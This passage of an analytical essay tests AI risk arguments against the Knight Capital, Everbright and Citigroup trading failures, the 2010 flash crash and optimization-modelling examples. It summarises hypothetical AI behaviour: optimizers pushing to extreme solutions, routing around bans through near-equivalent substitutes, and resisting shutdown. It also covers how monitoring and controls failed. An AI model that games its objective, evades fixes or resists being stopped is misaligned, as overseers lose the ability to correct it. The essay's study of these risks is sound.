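# Automated pricing and trading systems that act before human review, as evidence about AI risk

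## What changes when no one checks the output first

Automated pricing and trading systems set prices, place bids, or buy and sell securities without a person approving each action. Online sellers use them to adjust prices against competitors, advertisers use them to bid for space on web pages, and trading firms use them to trade shares, bonds and currencies. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, compared fast trading with aviation and reported that software already carried out most financial trading, while human traders mainly set strategies and monitored the programs.

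Some of these systems have failed expensively. In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Such failures are relevant to the dispute over whether advanced AI could be dangerous. Many arguments that it could be begin with optimizers, which are systems that search for the action that scores best on a stated objective. If the objective leaves out something people care about, the best-scoring action can be one that nobody wanted. People in operations research, who use mathematical models to plan things like schedules, routes or stock levels, know this problem well and treat it as part of the job.

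A production planner reads the schedule that a solver (the program that searches for one) produces, and the factory follows it only if the planner agrees. A trading program makes the trade itself, and a pricing program posts its price directly to a web page, where a customer may accept it within seconds. The planner can discard an absurd schedule before it takes effect, but by the time anyone reviews an absurd purchase by a trading program, the firm already owns the shares.

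### The operations research cycle

An analyst writes a model that specifies the quantities to decide, an objective to maximize or minimize, and the constraints any plan must satisfy. The solver returns the best-scoring plan. The analyst and the client look at it, and if it is absurd, they work out what the model lacks, add that, and solve again.

The textbook chapter *Optimized Diet* has an example small enough to follow in full. A snack bar must add vegetables to each dish to supply at least 0.5 mg of vitamin A, 15 mg of vitamin C and 4 g of fibre. Carrots cost €0.75 a kilogram and white cabbage €0.50. The owner also has a cellar of pickled cucumbers, which he values at only €0.15 a kilogram because he can hardly sell them. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the kilograms of carrot, cabbage and cucumber in a dish, none of them negative. The model is then:

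- Minimize the cost, 0.75x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.15x₃
- Vitamin A: 35x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ ≥ 0.5
- Vitamin C: 60x₁ + 300x₂ + 10x₃ ≥ 15
- Fibre: 30x₁ + 20x₂ + 10x₃ ≥ 4

The cheapest solution costs about €0.07 per dish and consists of 9.5 g of carrot, 38 g of cabbage and 290 g of pickled cucumber. The arithmetic is correct, but the dish is inedible because the model doesn't account for taste. Limiting cucumber to 100 g fixes this and raises the minimum cost to €0.09. At that price, a cook could serve a dish with 100 g of cucumber, 120 g of cabbage and 20 g of carrot.

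Sometimes one correction is not enough. *Optimized Diet* also retells a story about George Dantzig, a founder of the field, who tried to optimize his own diet by computer. The first solution included several litres of vinegar a day. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next solution included about 200 bouillon cubes. The chapter describes the story only as "not entirely out of the question", but the pattern is familiar. In an example from IBM's *Define all constraints*, a client wants a telecommunication network with at least two paths between every pair of nodes, and the solver returns one enormous loop through all of them. The loop satisfies the rule because any two nodes are connected in both directions around it. The client rejects it, and the designer adds limits on path length.

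Textbooks teach this as ordinary maintenance. *Fixing Improperly Working Models* (McCarl and Spreen, 1997) lists the "optimal" but unacceptable solution as one of four ways a model can go wrong. It traces such solutions to omitted constraints or variables, bad estimates, algebra mistakes, and numbers entered in the wrong place. An analyst can find the error by recalculating why an activity looked profitable, or by adding up the terms of a constraint by hand. *Optimization Tradecraft* (Brown and Rosenthal, 2008), drawing on hundreds of projects, advises setting bounds on every decision before solving the model. For example, an analyst could ask how many cars all the world's steel could make. An answer of 2.1 or 10 trillion reveals an error in the data or the model. The paper also warns that optimization has a reputation for "amplifying small changes in inputs into breathtaking changes in advice",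 but a client can decline that advice.

For *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people in the United States who build optimization models for logistics, healthcare, manufacturing and other fields. Most of the checking they described was informal: they looked over solutions for plausibility, which the study calls "sniff tests", and showed them to clients. One analyst with more than a decade of experience said that "99% of the time" the client then named something the model had left out. The study cannot give an error rate, because that number is one person's figure of speech and the researchers recruited six of the 15 through personal connections. It does show that experienced practitioners expect the first model to be wrong.

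The cycle also works at scale. DeJans (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, describes a planning model at a very large manufacturer. Its plans maximized profit but swung production between product lines from month to month, and neither the plants nor their suppliers could keep up. After the planners objected, the modelling team changed the model to maximize profit first and then, among the plans close to that maximum, select the one with the smallest monthly swings. The planners, who made the final choice throughout, also received a menu of near-optimal plans instead of a single answer. They could see, for instance, that the third-best plan gave up 0.3% of margin but avoided an awkward changeover. DeJans reports close to $400 million in added profit over two years.

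### What a skeptic infers, and how to test it

Solvers have always exploited mistakes in their models, and people have noticed, corrected the models and got useful plans. A skeptic about AI risk can argue from this record that an optimizer finding a harmful loophole is a routine engineering problem, and that engineers will deal with more powerful optimizers in much the same way.

This argument has some merit, but the record has two gaps. First, it consists of errors that analysts caught and contains almost nothing about errors they missed. A consultant whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed worried about untrained users "getting the wrong answer and not know it". Second, in all these examples the correction came before anyone acted. Exploited errors may be harmless because they are easy to correct, or only because someone reads the plan first.

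Systems that lack the inspection step can help separate these possibilities, and pricing and trading programs are good candidates. Many have objectives measured in money, they act within seconds, and their worst failures have left detailed records. The skeptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite the flash crash of 2010, a sudden plunge and recovery in American share prices, as a case where a failure led to new safeguards. Any conclusion from such cases calls for caution because famous failures are a selected sample, and a faulty order that an automatic check blocks at once rarely makes the news.

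### What the AI risk arguments predict

The AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki page last edited in 2016, that for most objectives people might give an advanced system, the best-scoring solution lies at an extreme of what is possible and looks weird or wrong to the people who wrote the objective. His example is a machine told to fill a cauldron. If the score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so the machine floods the building. Capping the score may not help. Suppose the machine scores 1 when the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. Pouring more water could still raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by guarding against a leak or a fault, so a system that maximizes its expected score would still flood the building.

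The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the general reason in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). A system that optimizes over n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. In the cauldron story, that variable is the depth of water on the floor.

According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, when designers forbid an optimizer's highest-scoring action, the next-best action is likely to be the most similar one the ban does not cover, because it shares whatever made the original score well. For example, a system whose goal is human happiness might plan to give people heroin. If the programmers add a penalty for heroin, its best plan might become cocaine. The page limits this claim to systems that search through options too numerous and varied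 for anyone to list the near-equivalents, and that lack an exact definition of what people value. The problem does not arise in noughts and crosses, because no other square is nearly equivalent to the centre.

In a comment on the same page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that sensible designers would ever build a system that maximizes an explicit quantity by any method not on a forbidden list. A trading program that maximizes profit within a list of limits is roughly such a system, whether or not he is right about advanced AI.

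Dantzig's diet also fits the claim. When he banned vinegar, his program recommended bouillon cubes instead. Both sides can accept that optimizers behave this way. The skeptic thinks a few rounds of correction will usually solve the problem, as they do with a list of foods. Yudkowsky worries about systems whose options keep growing. A weak system may behave well only because it cannot yet reach the extreme solutions, so fixes that work today would be weak evidence about how a stronger successor will behave.

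Another prediction is that a capable system would resist being stopped. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reasoned that a machine with the goal of playing good chess has a reason to stay on, because it cannot play chess when it is off. The text of an earlier talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), limits the prediction to machines that are not designed very carefully. The main objection, from Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), is that an algorithm's goals have meaning only within the set of options its designers defined. A chess program searches chess moves, and no chess move disables an off switch. The post then raises the obvious reply by asking about algorithms with a wider set of options. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a system's search includes actions that affect its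 own shutdown.

### Some market terms

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, often with a limit on the price. An exchange keeps unmatched orders in an order book, which lists offers to buy and offers to sell, each ranked by price. Suppose the book holds 100 shares for sale at $10.00, 300 at $10.02 and 500 at $10.10. A person who buys 600 shares pays $10.00 each for the first 100, $10.02 for the next 300 and $10.10 for the last 200, and the lowest remaining offer is then 1% higher than before. Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. This book has little liquidity, and it would have less if the sellers cancelled their orders, which programs can do in a fraction of a second.

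Large investors rarely send a large order whole. They use an execution algorithm, a program that splits the order into small ones and sends them to the market over time. Many of those small orders trade with a market maker, a firm that quotes a price to buy and a slightly higher price to sell, and hopes to earn the difference, called the bid-ask spread. Many market makers are also high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold positions briefly. Programs this fast may do very little searching. Baxter and Cartlidge note that they tend to use simple strategies, because a long calculation would lose them the trade.

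Online shops use repricing programs, which read rivals' prices and change the seller's own price according to a policy. They may do this many times a day with nobody watching. The policy is often a fixed rule that maps inputs to actions without searching, such as "Price at 0.9983 times the rival's price."

### Five questions to ask of each case

The word "algorithm" covers everything from that one-line rule to a system that learns its own strategy, and a large loss does not show which kind of program caused it. Five questions help sort the cases.

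1. Did the system search for actions, or follow a fixed rule? Edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy are claims about search. If a fixed rule did the damage, the case may still teach something about speed and missing oversight, but it is no evidence for either claim. A skeptic expects most of the famous failures to be of this kind, or plain software faults. People who accept the AI risk arguments expect the characteristic failures to appear where systems search, and to grow worse as the search widens.

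2. Did the harmful action score well on the system's own objective? A program that loses money for its owner when its objective is profit has usually just malfunctioned. An exception is the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option that looks best to be overestimated, in which the action scored well only on a mistaken estimate. A "yes" here suits both sides, since the cucumber dish also scored well. A "no" puts the case outside both the operations research pattern and the AI risk argument.

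3. After a fix, did the system itself find a similar way round? Arbital points out that people do this all the time when a law closes a loophole, so a trader who rewrites a program to evade a new rule does not count. The skeptic expects fixes to hold after a round or two. The AI risk argument implies that substitutes will keep turning up, at least in systems with rich enough options.

4. Did it act to avoid being stopped? The skeptic expects never. Omohundro's argument predicts resistance from systems capable enough to represent their own shutdown and do something about it. For a program whose only actions are buy and sell orders, both sides would predict none, so its absence there is weak evidence. A single clear instance would count for much more.

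5. What stopped it, and how fast compared with the harm? In operations research a person stops the bad plan before any harm occurs. If the skeptic is right that correction does not depend on a person reading every output, then automatic limits or alert staff should stop most failures while the losses are still small. Those who find the AI risk arguments convincing expect the stop to come late, or to come from something nobody had planned, such as the money running out. The number of minutes means little by itself: a delay of an hour is trivial for a mispriced book that nobody buys, and ruinous for a firm sending thousands of orders a minute.

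## Knight Capital and other single-firm trading failures

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012, partly for itself and partly for customers. On 1 August 2012, its software made unintended trades for about 45 minutes. The fullest public account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator.

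### How the router lost its stopping condition

Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm's system and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled each parent. One of its old functions, Power Peg, kept a running count of the shares it had traded. In simplified form, the code sent another child order as long as that count was below the number of shares in the parent order.

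Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the function that counted filled shares to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps and didn't retest Power Peg. If Power Peg had run after that, the count of filled shares would never have reached the number ordered. The fault did no harm for seven years because Knight wasn't using Power Peg.

In 2012, Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if Power Peg had been removed. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure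 required it.

When the program began on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

The router's faulty code turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. It averaged about 19,000 executions per customer order and about 1,500 per second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back (a short position). Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for every minute the router ran. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted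 for more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%.

The average execution was only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have let most orders through.

### The staff who were watching

Knight's employees could have caught the mistake before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The emails were triggered by a different set of orders, meant for trading before the 9:30 opening, but the same botched installation caused them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

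Senior employees saw large positions building up at the opening in an internal account for trades that the system could not match to an unfilled order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's total exposure. The unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times that limit. The firm's main monitoring program, PMON, displayed positions after the trades had happened and could not block new orders. It gave no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so users had to know them. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

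Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technologists searched for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a software failure, but here it caused flagged orders to start Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's staff had to work out what the firm's order router was doing from late and incomplete reports of trades it had already made. They could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault, but the SEC found that Knight had given its technologists no clear guidance on when to do so.

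Knight also had an earlier warning. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems in October 2011, a market-making desk mistakenly kept using the test data to generate quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It did not examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. The SEC criticized it for making only "changes designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". Knight's next failure came from an unrelated piece of software.

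### Everbright Securities, 2013

Everbright Securities, a state-controlled Chinese brokerage, had a department that traded exchange-traded funds, whose shares represent a basket of stocks. When a fund's price rose above the value of its basket, the department could buy the stocks, exchange them for fund shares and sell those at a profit. According to *光大乌龙指*, a commentary by Ouyang, a finance professor at Peking University, people decided when to trade and a program then sent the many orders needed.

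Zhang's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a Chinese university teaching case on internal controls, includes Everbright's own account of its trading error on 16 August 2013. The department involved had a trading limit of 80 million yuan for the day. At 11:02, a trader sent a group of orders worth no more than 2 million yuan. Three minutes later, the trading program generated 26,082 unintended orders within two seconds. These orders totaled 23.4 billion yuan, almost 300 times the daily limit, and 7.27 billion yuan of them were executed. Cai (2013), in *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright*, reported that the main Shanghai share index rose 5.96% within three minutes.

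Accounts of the trigger differ. According to Ouyang, the trader asked a programmer how to use a "resubmit" button to buy 24 stocks, and the programmer pressed it as a demonstration. The firm had never tested the button, and a wrong function call turned the 24 stocks into 24 complete baskets, each worth about a billion yuan. In Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013), an Everbright executive said the software automatically resent orders if it received no confirmation within 150 seconds. WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe* quotes a statement in which the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) attributed the orders to "program call errors and quota control failure". The CSRC's initial inquiry found no human operating error. On any of these accounts, software multiplied the order and then failed to enforce the 80 million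 yuan limit.

The more serious human errors came earlier. Chen (2013), in *Error costs Everbright millions*, reported the CSRC's findings that the firm had used the system for fewer than 15 trading days, had not tested it enough, and had never included the department in its internal risk controls. Speed may have been a motive, since an engineer told Caixin that skipping order verification cuts the time needed to place an order by more than half.

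Only the exchange's limits restricted the orders. The Shanghai Stock Exchange explained in its *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* that each order could trade only at the five best available prices, with any remainder cancelled, and that no share could rise by more than 10% in a day. These rules probably help explain why less than a third of the orders traded. But every order complied with the exchange's rules on price and size, and the exchange left brokers to check whether they could afford their purchases.

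The exchange's monitoring staff identified the account at 11:06 and phoned the firm at 11:07, just as Everbright's traders noticed the problem. Two minutes was a quick reaction for people, but the program had needed only two seconds to act. The firm reported that its traders cancelled the outstanding orders and shut the program down, but a source told Caixin that the program was still generating orders and the traders had to unplug the network cable and the power cord.

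Everbright then reduced its exposure by selling fund shares and taking short positions in index futures, which gain value when share prices fall. It did much of this before telling the public what had happened. The CSRC treated the afternoon sales as insider trading, fined the firm 523 million yuan and banned four managers from the markets for life. CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013) reported that the regulator also banned the firm indefinitely from most trading on its own account. Ouyang estimated that at that day's closing prices Everbright may have made money, while small investors who had bought near the peak lost more than 4%. Han, Cui and Meng concluded in *The Chinese Stock Markets on Trial* that the market as a whole was robust enough to withstand the orders.

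### Citigroup's London basket order, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). One unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket of shares came to $444 billion.

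The trader then checked a field that should have shown the basket's total value. The price feed was unavailable, so the software substituted a price of −1 and multiplied it by 58 million. The field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see for a sale.

Next, a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the "soft" ones, which the system allowed, without reading the whole list. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The "hard" blocks, which traders could not override, had meanwhile removed part of the basket. Later controls removed more:

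| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Execution system rejected on entry | 7 | $7 billion |
| Execution system suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Trader cancelled while still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Market bought before the cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

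Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value. The execution algorithm also limited the damage because it was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. It still sold 24 times the intended amount in 14 minutes, while an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader was the first person at the bank to recognize the mistake. At 09:07, a risk screen showed an $800 million position in the wrong direction, and after several attempts the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30. The staff who usually monitored such orders were on leave. The team covering for them did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. They were phoning other desks and checking newswires to find out why the market had fallen. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of those alerts, and that team raised the matter by email 20 minutes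 after the cancellation.

Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of a basket in London, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA concluded that a similar block would have prevented the incident. The bank added one in London 11 days after the incident. Another control suspended trading in any stock whose price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had loosened the threshold for this control from 5% to 15% during the market turbulence of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

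The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, found that Citigroup had tested its systems individually but had not tested how an order flowed through all of them. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also recounts an incident from May 2018. A client wanted matching orders to buy and sell about 3.5 million shares, and the exchange rejected both for exceeding its €20 million limit. Staff got round the limit by splitting the buy order in two and resending the first part, for 2 million shares. Only after the auction had closed did they notice that the exchange had also rejected the sell order. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

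### How the cases answer the five questions

None of the three programs found its harmful trades by searching. Knight's router repeated an instruction, and Everbright's program called the wrong function. Citigroup's execution algorithm may have done some optimizing when it scheduled the sales, but a person had entered their size.

The harmful trades at Knight and Everbright did not serve the purposes the programs were built for. Knight's router was supposed to fill 212 orders but traded far more than they required, and the Shanghai exchange described Everbright's orders as buying high and selling low. Citigroup's algorithm carried out its instructions as the bank expected, but the instructions were wrong. This makes it the closest of the three cases to those in operations research, where McCarl and Spreen list numbers entered in the wrong place among common modelling errors.

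Citigroup's case also suggests that errors can cause harm even when someone reads the plan first. The trader could inspect the basket before any of it reached the market, and one box showed a total more than 3,000 times too large. But the inspection lasted at most a couple of minutes, and the trader relied on a false figure. An analyst who discusses a schedule with a client is much more likely to notice that something is missing.

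No program got around a fix. None acted to avoid being stopped either, which both sides would expect of such simple software. Staff at all three firms had some trouble stopping their systems, but this was because procedures were missing and the controls were awkward to use.

The evidence on what stopped the failures is more mixed. People ended all three, after about 45 minutes at Knight, 2 at Everbright and 14 at Citigroup, but at Knight and Everbright most of the damage had already happened. Each firm also lacked an effective limit on its total trading. Knight had no automatic cap on the whole firm's exposure, although a US rule already required one, and Everbright's software did not enforce its daily quota. Brown and Rosenthal advise setting bounds on every decision before solving a model, which would also have covered the limit missing at Citigroup.

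A skeptic can fairly point out that such a limit works even if nobody understands the fault or reads each order. Citigroup already had one in New York, and Knight automatically shut down some strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their loss limits. But both firms had experienced smaller failures and still had not applied these simple protections everywhere.

### Is a router without a stopping condition an optimizer?

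Knight's router resembles the machine in Yudkowsky's cauldron example, but it sent too many orders for a different reason. Yudkowsky's machine would pour too much water even with an accurate gauge, because more water raises its expected score. Power Peg kept sending orders only because its share counter was broken, and with a working counter it would have stopped at the right number of shares.

An optimizer also compares actions and switches when another scores better. Nothing in the SEC's description suggests that Power Peg did this, and it kept sending orders while Knight's losses grew. The router may have done some limited searching in normal operation, for instance when choosing where to send an order, but the SEC traced the failure to the missing count.

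One could still describe Power Peg as minimizing the unfilled part of each order, with a sensor that always reported the order as unfilled. But that definition of an optimizer is broad enough to include a toilet cistern with a broken float, so it gives no reason to expect the extreme or inventive solutions that edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy predict. Knight is therefore not evidence for either claim. It is better evidence about people, because a group of professionals failed for 45 minutes to stop a program that did nothing to hinder them.

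Research on industrial accidents fits the case better. In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) apply the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident" theory, drawing on 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a trading firm. The theory holds that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and feed into one another so directly that people have little time to intervene. At Knight, a change from 2005 interacted with a flag reused in 2012, and the orders went straight to the market.

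Perrow also argued that safety features can cause accidents by adding complexity. In January 2023, for example, the New York Stock Exchange accidentally ran its main and backup systems at the same time. The main system then treated the opening auctions for more than 2,800 securities as already finished, so the exchange never held them, according to Markets Media's *SEC Fines NYSE $9m for Opening Auction Glitch* (2026). Bloomberg's *NYSE to Pay SEC $9 Million Tied to 2023 Market Outage Turmoil* (2026) reported that the mistake led to thousands of cancelled trades.

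Perrow's theory may be too pessimistic about Knight, since the SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure. Min and Borch recommend that trading firms copy organizations such as aircraft carriers, which have good safety records and investigate small failures before they become large ones. They add that such practices at individual firms can make the market as a whole less stable under some conditions.

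### What an enforcement order can and cannot show

Regulators' documents are the best sources on these failures because they give times, amounts and details of internal systems that firms would rarely publish. But the SEC wrote its order to establish that Knight had broken a rule requiring reasonable controls, so it concentrates on the missing controls. Its statements that a particular check could have prevented the loss are plausible but untestable. The order does not explain who decided to remove the new code, what they believed was wrong, or why nobody disconnected the router sooner.

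The firms also had reasons to accept the regulators' accounts. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and each British regulator gave Citigroup a 30% discount for settling. Official summaries can also be imprecise. The SEC's (2013) press release announcing Knight's $12 million penalty described more than 4 million orders, but the SEC's legal order describes 4 million executions from an unstated number of "millions" of orders.

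SHINE's *Court rejects appeal of former Everbright Securities executive against regulator* reported that Yang Jianbo, the department's former head, challenged his fine and lifetime ban in court and lost on appeal. The case was about insider trading, not the cause of the software failure. Zhang reports that, according to investigators, Everbright's programmers modified the trading system during the night after the incident, which may have compromised the technical evidence.

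Enforcement cases also cannot show how often controls fail. In its account of the Everbright incident, the Shanghai exchange reported that its monitoring system produced more than 100 abnormal-trading alerts a day, and that staff referred nearly 1,000 a year for further investigation. It added that mistaken orders happen every day in securities markets and that only the largest attract attention.

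## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Most of the programs involved seem to have done what their owners intended, whereas the failures at Knight, Everbright and Citigroup each began with one firm sending orders it did not want. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down nearly 1,000 points for the day, or about 9%. It lost about 600 of those points in five minutes.

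The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, investigated together, and their staffs published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the main passages of that account and examine the records of every trade in the market where the regulators believe the crash began.

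### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

That market was for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. A fund manager who owns shares can sell E-minis to protect against a fall in share prices, much as Everbright used index futures.

Share prices had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The regulators did not name the company, but the press had already identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. Waddell & Reed said it was just hedging against falling share prices (Barr, 2010, *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm?*).

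The firm used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. According to the regulators, the algorithm sold without regard to price or time.

At first, high-frequency traders and investors who meant to keep the contracts absorbed some of the sales. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought E-minis and sold either the individual stocks in the index or shares in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

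The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 p.m. High-frequency traders, who had accumulated contracts early in the decline, sold about 2,000 of them. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this "hot-potato" volume because the firms were rapidly passing the same contracts to one another.

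By 2:45:28 the sell program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini traded, paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010, revised 2014) calculated that the E-mini fell 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it. By 3:08 it was back near its earlier price.

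### Penny shares and automatic shutdowns

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) quote these prices in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same title. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level.

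These prices came from "stub quotes". Some market makers were required to quote prices continuously, so when they didn't want to trade, they offered to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that the market makers never expected anyone to accept these offers. But a market order trades at the best price available, even if that is a stub quote. The crash also triggered many small investors' stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once a share falls to a chosen price.

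The better quotes had disappeared partly because of safety measures. Trading firms program their systems to pause when prices move unusually far, because the data may be faulty and the firm could lose a lot of money before anyone checks. On 6 May, many systems paused at about the same time. Staff then had to decide whether to resume, and some firms cut back their trading or left the market. Firms that normally filled small investors' orders from their own holdings began to send most of those orders to the exchanges, which added to the selling.

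One firm that stops quoting does little harm if its competitors continue. But if they all use similar thresholds, they may stop together, and each withdrawal makes the next price move larger and more likely to trip another firm's threshold. This case fits well with Min and Borch's warning that sound safety practices at individual firms can make the whole market less stable.

The New York Stock Exchange halted automatic trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, Accenture at 2:46:10 and 3M at 2:50:36, but the shares kept falling. According to CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, this happened because orders went to other venues, which may have had fewer buyers. CME Group had an interest in finding the cause outside its own markets, but the timing of Accenture's fall to a penny is consistent with its explanation.

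After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled trades that were 60% or more away from earlier prices but let many other trades at very low prices stand. The investment magazine aiCIO pointed out that some firms that had kept buying during the crash lost millions because of the cancellations, which gives them a reason to leave the market sooner next time.

### Why the volume target misfired

The sell program used trading volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb. This usually works, because heavily traded markets tend to have many willing buyers. On 6 May, however, volume rose while buyers were leaving the market.

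A program selling 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume needs about 833,000 contracts of total trading. Over the previous three days, an average of about 5,900 E-minis had traded per minute, and at that rate the order would have taken roughly 2 hours and 20 minutes. During the crash, volume per minute was almost eight times its level earlier in the day, and the program finished in about 20 minutes.

Suppose that investors who intend to keep their positions trade 10,000 contracts a minute. The program's target is 9% of that, or 900 contracts. If high-frequency traders then add 40,000 contracts to the volume by trading among themselves, the target rises to 4,500, although the investors want no more contracts than before. On 6 May, high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. Nine percent of that is about 2,400, or about 1,200 if the regulators counted each trade once for the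 buyer and again for the seller. Either number is far larger than the 200 contracts those traders added to their holdings.

The program's own sales also added to the volume. If each contract it sold changed hands n times within a minute, 100 sales added 100n to the volume and 9n to the next minute's target. The feedback factor, the number by which a loop multiplies a quantity on each cycle, was therefore 0.09n. With n = 5 the factor is 0.45, and each contract sold eventually leads the program to sell about 0.8 more contracts earlier than it otherwise would have. The factor exceeds 1 only if each contract changes hands more than 11 times. It is unclear whether that ever happened, so the loop may have sped up the selling without being able to sustain itself. The order's fixed size also limited the loop.

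Albert Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, concluded in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the jump in volume made the program sell faster and probably increased its temporary effect on the price. The CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, said in remarks quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading* that high volume in volatile markets "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity".

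The case resembles the AI risk argument in that the algorithm's target differed from its purpose. According to aiCIO, the purpose was to avoid pushing down the price. The target was based on volume, and the algorithm kept following volume after volume had stopped tracking liquidity. If the regulators are right, the target also left out price, which the seller cared about.

But Russell's argument is about systems that push a neglected variable to an extreme because this improves their score. The crash is a clear example of a badly chosen measure, though not of an optimizer exploiting one. The sell program gained nothing from higher volume and did not search for ways to raise it. It responded to volume much as a thermostat responds to temperature, and its sales distorted the measurement only as a side effect.

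### What the account records show

Kirilenko and colleagues had access to exchange records that researchers rarely see, which identified the buyer's and seller's accounts for every regular E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. More than 15,000 accounts traded on the day of the crash.

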